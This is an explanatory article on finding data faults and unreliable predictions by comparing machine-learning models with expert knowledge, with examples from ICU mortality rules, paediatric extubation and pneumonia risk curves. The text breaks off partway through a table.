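# Using disagreement between predictive models and expert knowledge to find anomalies and unreliable inputs

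## What does it mean for a model and an expert to disagree?

A predictive model is a mathematical rule that a computer works out from past examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as a home's floor area and the outside temperature, with an outcome, such as the gas the home burned that day. The computer adjusts the rule until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. People then use the rule to predict outcomes they do not yet know.

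People in the field usually have other knowledge they can compare with a model's prediction. A heating engineer knows roughly how much heat a farmhouse needs in January, and a physicist can check that energy in matches energy out. When that knowledge differs greatly from the prediction, the case is worth checking. "Expert" here means any source of knowledge that the model did not learn from its training data, whether a person, a physical law, a written rule, or a language model standing in for a person.

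### What a model learns, and where that stops

The training distribution is the population the examples came from, such as cases from particular hospitals and years, or particular kinds of home. Developers usually hold back some of the examples, fit the model to the rest, and report its accuracy on the part they held back. This is a fair test of whether the model has learned general patterns instead of memorising cases, but a weak test of anything else, because the held-back cases come from the same population. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes this as a contract under which training and test examples share one distribution, and adds that deployment often breaks it.

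Suppose a heating model was trained on flats of 30 to 120 square metres. Those flats may fit a rule in which gas use keeps rising with floor area just as well as one in which it levels off above 120 square metres. The two rules give very different predictions for a farmhouse of 400 square metres, and testing them on flats can't determine which is right.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One of their measures was AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the models still performed well elsewhere. Over the eight findings that the first hospital shared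 with Stanford, one classifier's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824.

But a doctor needs a yes or a no, so someone must choose a cut-off score. With the cut-offs tuned at the first hospital, the share of true edema (fluid in the lungs) cases that the same classifier detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, while its AUC for edema stayed above 0.82. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at a new hospital drops by the same amount, the order stays the same, but almost no patients reach the cut-off. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a milder case in a fake-news classifier. On topics absent from training, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.81 while AUC stayed high.

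Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 chest X-ray models and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. Over all the new images, models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on new data (a correlation of 0.86). But within a subset of 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 images, the correlation was −0.60, so the models that did best on familiar data tended to do worst. The researchers used an algorithm to search for such a subset, so it is not a typical sample.

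### Unfamiliar inputs, odd records and wrong predictions

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the cases the model learned from. An anomaly is a record or event that is unusual in the world, or that someone wrote down incorrectly. A model error is a prediction that differs from the truth. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone, so a detector for one can miss the others.

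An OOD input, an anomaly and a model error can each occur without the other two. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that separates sitting birds from flying ones, trained on data in which all the sitting birds were in trees. A bird sitting on snow is OOD for this classifier, even though the bird itself is ordinary and the classifier may well label it correctly. A once-in-a-decade freeze with extreme gas use is an anomaly, but if the heating model's training records include such a freeze, the model may still predict the gas use well. An error can occur for an ordinary flat on an ordinary day in March, when the model predicts 12 units and the meter shows 20.

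In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a model's errors are what matter for safety. They study runtime monitors, which watch a working model and reject suspect predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output equals the truth, and say a monitor should reject any input outside that set, whether it looks familiar or strange.

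To see how far OOD detection falls short of this, they simulated a perfect detector. They took three standard image collections and paired each with nine sets of foreign images: new kinds of object, images with altered brightness or sharpness, and images doctored to fool a classifier. They knew which images were foreign, so they knew which ones a perfect detector would reject. With new kinds of object, the easiest case, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most runs, because the model also fails on familiar images. With the other foreign sets, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

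They also point out that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. When they brightened photographs moderately, accuracy dropped by about 13% but stayed above 80%, and whether those photographs count as OOD is a matter of choice. Kaur and colleagues would decide by whether an input belongs to the distribution that people intend the model to handle, which includes birds on snow. One version of their method uses expert guidance to describe that distribution.

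OOD detection can still be useful even if monitors should be judged by the model's errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, tested monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Under the heaviest visual noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images. A monitor that reads the model's internal values caught about 6% of those errors, presumably because the noise disturbed those values too. A crude OOD check on brightness, saturation and similar properties rejected every image. But it also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, when the model was still right on 68% of them.

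In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. One common family instead measures how far the input's features, the internal numbers by which a network represents an image, lie from the features of training images. Another measures how unsure the model is about which label to give.

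Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. The network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so when they showed it dogs, it gave them almost the same features as cats. A detector based on feature distance did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.537. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. A model can be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects and several labels fit, and it can be confident about a strange image. For models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. Performance improved only slowly with model size.

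Some poor results may come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained a class the model had trained on, and correcting this raised a detector's AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. A similar correction would not help in the dog example, because the training data never contained the missing knowledge, which anyone familiar with dogs could supply.

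### Scoring the disagreement

Go back to the farmhouse. The heating model predicts 40 units of gas for a January day. An engineer expects 90, give or take 10. The discrepancy score is the gap between them divided by the expert's uncertainty:

discrepancy = |model − expert| ÷ expert's uncertainty = |40 − 90| ÷ 10 = 5

The division matters because a gap of 50 means little by itself. If the engineer had said 90 give or take 50, the score would be 1 and the case would hardly merit review. A score above a chosen threshold is a flag, which sends the input, or the rule or range of inputs behind it, for review. If "give or take 10" were a true standard deviation on a bell curve, a score of 5 would arise by chance less than once in a million. People seldom estimate their own uncertainty that well, so it is safer to use the score to decide what to review first than to treat it as a probability.

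Scientists who work with simulators have long used a close relative of this score. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, describe a procedure called history matching, which looks for simulator settings whose outputs come acceptably close to what people have observed. *Uncertainty quantification of dynamic earthquake rupture simulations* gives the usual measure, called implausibility:

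implausibility = |observation − prediction| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Here σ₁ is the error in the observation, σ₂ is the error from replacing a slow simulator with a fast approximation, and σ₃ is an allowance for differences between the simulator and reality. σ₃ is the hardest to estimate, and leaving it out produces overconfident predictions. Researchers normally set the cutoff at 3, according to *In silico identification of potential calcium dynamics and sarcomere targets*, which applied the method to a model of the rat heart.

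The farmhouse's score of 5 is well above that threshold, but it counts only the engineer's uncertainty. If the model's prediction had an uncertainty of 20, the combined version would give 50 ÷ √(10² + 20²), or about 2.2, and the farmhouse would not be flagged. Which version is better depends on how reliable the model's stated uncertainty is. Including it avoids flagging predictions that were known to be rough, but a model that reports large uncertainties can then go unreviewed.

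Goldstein and colleagues also warn against using one allowance for all inputs, since a simulator's approximations can be harmless for some and serious for others. The engineer's estimates might likewise be accurate to within 5 units for a modern flat but no better than 30 for a draughty old mill.

### What can lie behind a disagreement

A score of 5 establishes that two numbers are far apart. At least five different things could have produced the gap on the farmhouse:

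- The model is wrong. It learned from flats, and its rule levels off where real gas use does not.
- The record is wrong. Someone typed 40 square metres instead of 400, and the prediction is a sensible one for the wrong house.
- The expert is wrong. The owners insulated the walls last summer and nobody told the engineer.
- The two are answering different questions. The model predicts what the household will burn, and the engineer has worked out what it would take to keep every room at 21 degrees.
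- The world has changed. Gas prices have doubled since the engineer last visited and people now heat one room, or a new meter counts in different units.

More than one of these causes can hold at once, and telling them apart takes evidence beyond the two numbers, such as a meter reading or the original form. The last cause can make the model wrong as easily as the expert. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists demographic change, policy adaptation and measurement practices among the sources of such shifts. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Sometimes the relationship between input and outcome changes, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls concept shift, and a rule that was once correct becomes wrong for the same inputs.

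A model can also be wrong in a way that no test on held-back data reveals, because of a hidden confounder. This is an unrecorded factor that affects both an input and the outcome, and so distorts the relationship the model learns. Suppose the heating model uses the thermostat setting but has no record of whether anyone is home. People at home turn the thermostat up, but they also burn gas by cooking and showering, and the model counts that gas as part of the thermostat's effect. Its predictions for occupied flats, including the held-back ones, are still good because their occupants have the same habits. But if a landlord turns up the heating in an empty flat to protect the pipes, the model predicts too much gas.

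*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) gives a hospital example of the same kind of problem. A model may link a disease to an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays, then miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking. If the first hospital sends its sicker patients to the machine that prints the marking, severity of illness is the confounder.

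### Why not use the model's confidence, or distance from the training data?

Both are easier to get because neither needs an expert. Confidence comes from the model's own output, for instance how far a score sits from the cut-off. Its weakness is that it comes from the same rule that produced the mistake. When Chapagai and colleagues used confidence to separate right from wrong among the findings their X-ray models reported as present, the AUC ranged from 0.607 to 0.685 across models and sites, which is better than guessing but not enough for a dependable alarm. Confidence can also become less reliable just when people need it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, and found that they became "over-confidently wrong" as inputs moved away from the training data.

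Distance from the training data has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether the prediction is good. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) objects that distribution shift detectors in general ignore how much a shift affects performance, so they also flag harmless shifts.

A discrepancy between model and expert can reveal a problem that other checks miss, as with the empty flat. The flat's size, thermostat setting and weather are all ordinary, so a distance check would not flag it, and the model may be confident in its prediction. An engineer who has been told that nobody lives there would expect a lower figure. But the comparison is only possible where an expert has a view and can supply a figure, and it gives no warning when the expert and the model share a fault. If both had relied on the form with the mistyped floor area, they might have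 agreed closely on a number that was far too low.

Outside knowledge also has to be relevant to the prediction itself. Chapagai and colleagues measured whether the heatmap of image regions behind each X-ray prediction was concentrated inside the chest. A heatmap in the right part of the body is weak evidence that the disease is there, and adding this measure to a confidence-based error detector never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. For one of the two classifiers, it made the detector worse on the Hanoi data.

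## How can clinicians' judgements be compared with a model rule by rule?

A hospital model may make predictions for tens of thousands of patients, more than any clinician has time to review. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) instead broke a model into short rules and asked clinicians about those.

Their model predicted whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. They trained it on MIMIC-II, a public dataset covering 2001 to 2008 at one Boston hospital. They used 24,508 cases, each with 17 inputs such as age, heart rate, blood test results and type of admission. Where a measurement changed over time, they used the worst value from the first 24 hours.

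### From a model to a list of rules

The rules came from RuleFit, a method that Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, designed to be accurate but still readable. It starts with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 75 and, if so, whether their blood pressure is below 80. A single small tree usually predicts poorly, so the computer builds many in sequence and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones, a technique called boosting.

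Next, the computer turns each path through a tree into a rule by joining the answers along it. One path might become "age over 75, and systolic blood pressure below 80, and coma score below 10". A patient who meets every condition scores 1 on that rule and everyone else scores 0, so each rule picks out a subgroup of patients. Such rules are easy to read. In a non-medical example from Friedman and Popescu, people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are not married have higher odds of going to bars and nightclubs.

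The trees for the intensive-care model produced about 2,000 rules. A technique called LASSO then shortened the list. It treats the prediction as a weighted sum of the rules:

sum = a₀ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ

Each r is a rule's 1 or 0 for the patient, and each a is that rule's weight. For an outcome like death, a further formula converts the sum into a probability. The computer chooses the weights that minimise

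error on the training data + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₖ|)

The part after the plus sign is a penalty on the weights. A rule keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, and most rules end up with a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer rules. In this case 126 remained, each with three to five inputs.

The rules were also reasonably accurate. On the 30% of cases that Gennatas and colleagues held back, the rules had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals predicted correctly. A random forest, which also combines many trees, reached 67.3%, although an earlier comparison had found it to be the best of several methods on this dataset.

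### Why clinicians judge rules and not patients

Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) each judged all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average. At the same pace, judging 24,508 patients would take each clinician about 133 hours, and would also require weighing 17 inputs per patient, compared with three to five per rule.

Comparing judgements by rule also helps statistically, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a doctor judged the risk correctly. A patient at low risk may still die. A subgroup of several hundred patients has a death rate, which researchers can compare with the doctor's judgement. A disputed rule also involves only a few inputs, which narrows down where to look for the cause of the disagreement.

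Experts could instead write the rules themselves, as they did for the "expert systems" of the 1960s to 1990s. Gennatas and colleagues note that such systems needed very large numbers of rules and usually ended up incomplete.

Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, tried to predict unplanned hospital visits among 214 cancer patients who logged their symptoms in a phone app. An expert wrote seven warning conditions, such as strong diarrhoea, or fever together with fatigue, joint pain and cough. These caught none of the recorded events. Rules that a computer learned from the diaries caught 6 of 32 critical entries in the test data, with 122 false alarms. If a missed entry counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio the researchers used, never raising an alarm would have scored better. But two oncologists found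 the learned rules easy to understand, thought six of the seven they reviewed were reasonable, and suggested ways to sharpen some of them. This suggests that judging a rule is easier than writing one, though the evidence is weak because only one expert wrote the conditions and the data included only 54 unplanned visits.

Reviewing rules can miss problems because clinicians see only the rules that LASSO kept, and a rule that looks right for a subgroup can still be badly wrong for some patients within it. Gennatas and colleagues think their results might have been better if clinicians had judged all 2,000 rules. At the pace above, that would have taken each clinician about 11 hours.

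### Two rankings and the difference between them

The survey showed one rule at a time, in random order. For each input in the rule, the clinician saw the median and range in the subgroup, and the same figures for all patients. The clinician then rated how belonging to the subgroup affects the risk of death, choosing one of five answers from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". The survey did not show how many patients in the subgroup had died, so clinicians could not adjust their answers to match.

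The researchers compared rankings because the clinicians' answers, given on a five-point scale, and death rates are in different units. They averaged the clinicians' answers for each rule and ranked the 126 rules from lowest to highest perceived risk. Then they ranked the same rules by the actual death rate in each subgroup.

rank difference = rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' answers

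A rule ranked 30th by death rate and 79th by the clinicians' answers has a rank difference of −49, which means the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than it was. The death rate comes from the model's training data, so a large difference can point to a fault in the data as well as in the model.

Before looking at the disagreements, the researchers checked that the clinicians' answers reflected real differences in risk. They sorted the rules into five groups by perceived risk, and the actual death rate rose from each group to the next. The clinicians' answers matched the data on most rules, which made the exceptions worth investigating.

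### What the largest disagreements revealed

Gennatas and colleagues looked closely at the six rules (5%) where clinicians' estimates of risk were furthest above the risk in the data, and the six (5%) where they were furthest below it.

One of these rules led to the discovery of a coding problem in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. According to a UCSF hospital handbook, the scale adds up scores for eye opening, speech and movement, and runs from 3 (totally unresponsive) to 15 (normal). Intubated patients cannot speak because they have a breathing tube in the windpipe, so the handbook leaves speech out of their total and marks the result with a T.

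The disputed rule picked out patients with very low coma scores and a fast heart rate. Clinicians ranked these patients 43 places higher for risk than they ranked by actual death rate. The clinicians were right about what such a score normally means. But in MIMIC-II, intubated patients whose responsiveness nobody could assess have the lowest possible score, and the researchers' data did not show who was intubated. The dataset's maintainers confirmed this coding.

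A later release, MIMIC-III, made it possible to separate the two groups. Mortality was 0.28 among the 1,236 patients who had a score below 8 and were not intubated, and 0.19 among the 6,493 intubated patients. A model that has only the score can't distinguish the two groups. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, mortality in the combined group would be about 0.20, and the model would underestimate the danger to patients who really were unresponsive. Intubation was a hidden confounder because it changed the recorded score and was also associated with a different risk of death.

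The problem persists in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, where intubated patients get the lowest score for speech. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients*, used this version to study drugs that prevent blood clots in patients with a brain haemorrhage. The scoring affected 34% of complete assessments, so they repeated their analysis with the movement score alone, which a breathing tube does not affect. The death rate with early treatment, relative to the rate without it, barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. So a coding fault of this kind need not distort every study that uses the data.

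*Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* (2024) describes the opposite convention, in which MIMIC patients whom staff cannot assess because of sedation or ventilation typically get a normal score of 15 if their brain function is otherwise intact. The paper cites a repository of shared code for processing the database, so the code may substitute 15 for the original entry. It also warns that sedated patients elsewhere can get anything from 3 to 15, depending on who fills in the form. A model trained under one convention could make serious errors in a hospital that uses another.

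Two more of the disputed rules revealed a problem with the oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in a patient's arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is normally a good sign, and clinicians rated patients who had one as low-risk, but more of these patients died than the clinicians' ratings implied.

In this dataset, 54% of patients had no recorded ratio, and the researchers filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. This did more harm than it would have if the gaps had been random, because only 6% of patients without a ratio were intubated, compared with 60% of those with one. The two disputed rules covered ratios above roughly 337 and 342, just over the filled-in value. They therefore excluded everyone whose ratio was missing and kept a group in which most patients were intubated.

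Among patients with a ratio above 337, mortality was 0.13 for those who were intubated and 0.046 for those who were not. With 60% intubated, the mixture comes to

0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.046 ≈ 0.10

which matches the death rate for one of the disputed rules. The clinicians' low estimate fits the 0.046. They were thinking about lungs, while the model had learned who was on a ventilator, much as an earlier pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with noticing the problem of the missing ratios before them.

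Comparing lists of important inputs would probably have missed this. The oxygen ratio was the most important input both for predicting deaths and for the clinicians' answers, so the model and the clinicians would have seemed to reason alike. Leaving intubation out of the data would not have been enough either, because the other inputs predicted it with 97% accuracy.

Other disagreements looked like mistakes by the clinicians. In four rules, they seem to have underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood, although earlier research links both to mortality. In two rules where the patients' median age was about 81, they ranked the patients' risk more than 40 places too high. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not raise the risk of dying in intensive care if the patient is otherwise in fairly good condition.

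The conclusion about age is less secure than the findings about intubation, because no separate record confirms it. The clinicians may also have lacked a relevant fact. Both rules exclude patients with the lowest coma scores, which intubated patients have, so the two subgroups probably contain few intubated patients. The survey did not show this, and a clinician who knew that an 81-year-old was breathing without a tube might have given a lower estimate.

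### What happens when the disputed rules go

When a disagreement exposes a fault in the data, the best response is to correct the data. Gennatas and colleagues also tried a cruder method that needs no investigation, in which they repeatedly removed the most disputed remaining rules, refitted the model and tested it.

They ran the test on three sets of patients. The first was the 30% held back from the original data. The second had the same patients as the original data, but the database team had since rebuilt their records, which changed the recorded values of inputs such as heart rate. The third had new patients, treated between 2008 and 2012.

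On the original data, removing rules made the model worse. LASSO had chosen every rule because it helped predict deaths in that data, and a rule that depends on a quirk in the coding keeps helping as long as the quirk remains. On the rebuilt records and on the new patients, removing the most disputed rules improved the model. But when only the 53 least disputed rules remained, performance fell, presumably because the model had become too simple.

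Removing disputed rules also reduced the amount of data the model needed. When the researchers trained on the original data and tested on the rebuilt records, a model limited to the less disputed rules stopped improving at around 400 patients, compared with around 800 for a model using all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the training and test data both came from the rebuilt records.

They also tried a gentler version that keeps every rule but makes it more expensive to give weight to a disputed one. It minimises

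error + λ × the sum, over all rules, of (1 + γ × |rank difference| ÷ (s + 4 × s_max)) × weight²

Here s is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers for that rule, and s_max is the largest such value for any rule. When γ is zero, the clinicians' answers have no effect. Their objection to a rule counts slightly more when they agreed more closely, which makes s smaller. The difference is slight because the denominator always lies between four and five times s_max. This version also did better on the later data and no better on the original data.

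Someone still has to choose how many rules to drop, or how large γ should be. People usually try several values on held-back data and keep the best. If that data comes from the original source, the best value will tend to be the one that uses no expert input. Gennatas and colleagues therefore say the choice needs a separate dataset, ideally from another institution. All of their data came from one hospital.

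### A second trial, with children on ventilators

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tried the method in a different hospital setting, predicting when children are ready for extubation (removal of the breathing tube). If doctors remove the tube too early, the child may need it again, and if they wait too long, the ventilator can injure the lungs.

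The researchers used records of 1,436 intubations from two children's intensive care units in the same health system. They divided the records into four-hour windows. For each window, the model predicted whether the child would come off the ventilator 12 hours later and stay off it for at least 48 hours. They trained the model on patients from one unit, then tested it on later patients from that unit and on patients from the other.

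RuleFit started from 96 rules and kept 46. Twenty-five clinicians, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, judged the remaining rules, taking less than 30 seconds per rule. Their answers generally agreed with the data. Differences in success rate accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their average answers.

To find the exceptions, the researchers divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. The most disputed rule ranked 1st by success rate in the training data, the lowest of all 46, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd. The standard deviation of their answers for that rule was 0.65.

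(1 − 43) ÷ 0.65 = −42 ÷ 0.65 ≈ −65

Like the farmhouse score, this divides a gap by the expert's uncertainty. But the uncertainty here is how much the clinicians differed from one another, and clinicians can agree and still be wrong.

Dividing by that spread strongly affects which rules stand out. One rule had a rank difference of 9, but it scored 31 because the clinicians were almost unanimous (a standard deviation of 0.29). Another had a rank difference of −22 but scored −21 because the clinicians were divided (1.06). Gennatas and colleagues had limited this effect to 20% in their gentler version.

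Ranks can also mislead, because a rule's score depends partly on which other rules are in the survey. Clinicians judged that one of the three most disputed rules made no difference to a child's chances. They thought most of the other rules described children with worse chances than average, so this rule came 32nd of 46 in their ranking, compared with 17th in the ranking from the data.

The rule that scored −65 covered children who had been on the ventilator for exactly 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had no note from 8 to 12 hours earlier that they were ineligible for a breathing trial. In the training data, none of the windows matching this rule ended in a successful extubation 12 hours later. The success rate was 0.2 in the later patients from the same unit and 0.4 in the other unit. The zero rate in training came from a small part of the data, since each intubation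 has only one window that ends at the 12-hour mark.

The clinicians may also have been wrong. Digitale and colleagues suspect that they took "12 hours" to mean that doctors considered the child ready to come off the ventilator by then, in which case the child probably had healthy lungs and good prospects. But the rule only meant that the child was still on the ventilator at 12 hours, and half of all intubations lasted more than four days.

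The clinicians and the model may also have been estimating different things, as with the engineer and the heating model. The survey asked about the chance of a successful extubation, but in the data, a child whose doctors did not try to remove the tube counted the same as a child for whom the attempt failed. The researchers acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube.

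They then compared the original model with seven versions that used the clinicians' answers. One penalized disputed rules more heavily, and the other six each dropped between 1 and 11 of them.

| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit | Gain in other unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, no expert input | 0.8171 | 0.7912 | |
| Disputed rules penalised | 0.8123 | 0.7957 | 0.005 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.8142 | 0.7970 | 0.006 |
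| 3 rules dropped | 0.8144 | 0.7986 | 0.007 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.8130 | 0.7971 | 0.006 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.8096 | 0.7967 | 0.006 |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.8081 | 0.7945 | 0.003 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.8084 | 0.7956 | 0.004 |

As in the Boston data, expert input made the model slightly worse where it was trained and slightly better elsewhere, and dropping more than a few rules lost part of the gain. But the gain, a rise in AUC from 0.791 to 0.799, is tiny. Out of 1,000 pairs of windows, each pairing one with a successful extubation and one without, the model puts about seven more in the right order. Digitale and colleagues say that this is unlikely to matter clinically, perhaps because the two units were not very different.

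Picking the best of seven versions slightly overstates the gain, which is 0.007 for the best version and about 0.005 on average. Every version beat RuleFit in the other unit, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent successes because the versions share most of their rules and would tend to perform similarly. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for only three versions (those with 1, 3 and 5 rules dropped), and the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

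The version with three rules dropped also had the highest AUC of the seven in the original unit, by 0.0002, so someone choosing among the seven without seeing the other unit's data would have picked the same one. But that person would have had no reason to use any of them, since RuleFit did better than all seven in the original unit. The researchers acknowledge that they had no third dataset on which to make the choice.

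### Letting experts rewrite the rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave clinicians a larger role. Their system, developed on second-by-second readings from 1,702 intensive-care patients in Guangzhou, warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure or blood oxygen. They used LASSO to cut 3,198 rules to 389. Three experts then scored each rule from 1 (implausible) to 3 (consistent with clinical practice). The researchers dropped a rule if it scored 1 and was also in the least accurate third, so an implausible rule could stay if it was accurate enough.

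After this and other exclusions, 180 rules remained. A panel of 15 experts then looked at the patients who had triggered each rule and changed the rule's conditions where they saw fit. The computer then reset the thresholds. The F1 score on held-out patients from the same hospital rose from 0.48 with the original rules to 0.52 after LASSO and 0.56 in the final system.

The experts saw no results from the test data while they worked. When the researchers tested the final system on patients from MIMIC-III, it reached an F1 score of 0.53, against 0.48 for the best version of the random forest from which the rules came. This improvement is larger than the one in the children's study, but it is harder to attribute to the experts, because the final system differed from the random forest in several ways: LASSO, the removal of rules, the new conditions and the reset thresholds. The researchers did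 not test the same process without experts.

The final system also gave less warning than the best random forest. In MIMIC-III it caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, typically 20 minutes ahead. The random forest caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes ahead, but with more false alarms per event caught.

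## How do learned risk curves show where a model should not be trusted?

A rule combines several inputs, so a clinician who disputes it still has to work out which input is at fault. A generalised additive model (GAM) instead gives each input its own risk curve, which shows how much that input raises or lowers the predicted risk at every point in its range. An expert can check each curve against what they already know, for instance that failing kidneys are dangerous.

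### Adding up the curves

For an outcome such as death, the model has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The baseline b is the same for everyone, and each f is the risk curve for one input x. A GAM lets each curve take whatever shape fits the data, whereas in logistic regression, an older and simpler method, every f is a straight line.

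Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model on records of pneumonia patients. The baseline was about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old added 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C added at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever and nothing else unusual, the sum is

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85

which converts to a risk of about 30%. Being under 50 subtracted about 0.27, so a 45-year-old with the same fever would have a risk of about 19%.

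The GAM's simple form did not reduce its accuracy. On 4,352 held-back patients, it had an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Adding ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, raised the GAM's AUC to 0.858.

Some of the curves revealed gaps in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal, and the database stored them as 0, along with rates nobody had measured. The model had therefore learned nothing about that range, and the flat stretch is not evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. The age curve dipped after 100, but the dataset had very few patients that old. To test how much such details depended on chance, the researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data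 and drew a band showing how much the curve varied. Above age 90, the band was wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

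In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. But the model was meant for deciding whom to admit. If a hospital sent an asthmatic patient home because of a low risk score, the patient would miss the intensive care that had kept the death rate low.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could change its single asthma weight by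 hand.

When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later, their model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the odds of death were 20% lower for asthma, 18% lower for chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for chest pain.

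An expert can repair such a curve by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But it is hard to tell from the data how much to raise it, since most of the asthmatic patients had received intensive care. If the expert instead deletes the input and retrains the model, the remaining curves change, and the curve for a related input, such as wheezing, could then include part of the false effect.

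### How treatment thresholds leave marks on a curve

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so someone has to know in advance that it should raise the risk. With a measurement such as blood pressure, the shape of the curve can itself be suspicious. Lengerich and colleagues look for sudden jumps in risk at a particular value and for reversals, where risk stops rising and starts to fall as a patient's condition gets worse.

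The pneumonia data showed both an abrupt jump and a reversal. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, fell below 80. Risk reversed for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and patients above 5 mg/dL were more likely to survive. These changes probably reflect treatment, because doctors often start treatments at round numbers and the body is unlikely to change abruptly at one.

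To show how this could happen, the researchers simulated patients whose untreated risk rises smoothly with a blood measurement. The risk that appears in hospital records is a mixture:

observed risk = share untreated × untreated risk + share treated × treated risk

Suppose untreated risk is 5% multiplied by the level of the measurement, and treated risk is 15% at every level. Treatment lowers risk for anyone above level 3 and raises it for anyone below. The table shows what the records would contain both if doctors treated everyone at level 5 or above and if they followed that threshold only loosely.

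| Level | Untreated risk | Observed, strict threshold | Share treated, loose threshold | Observed, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
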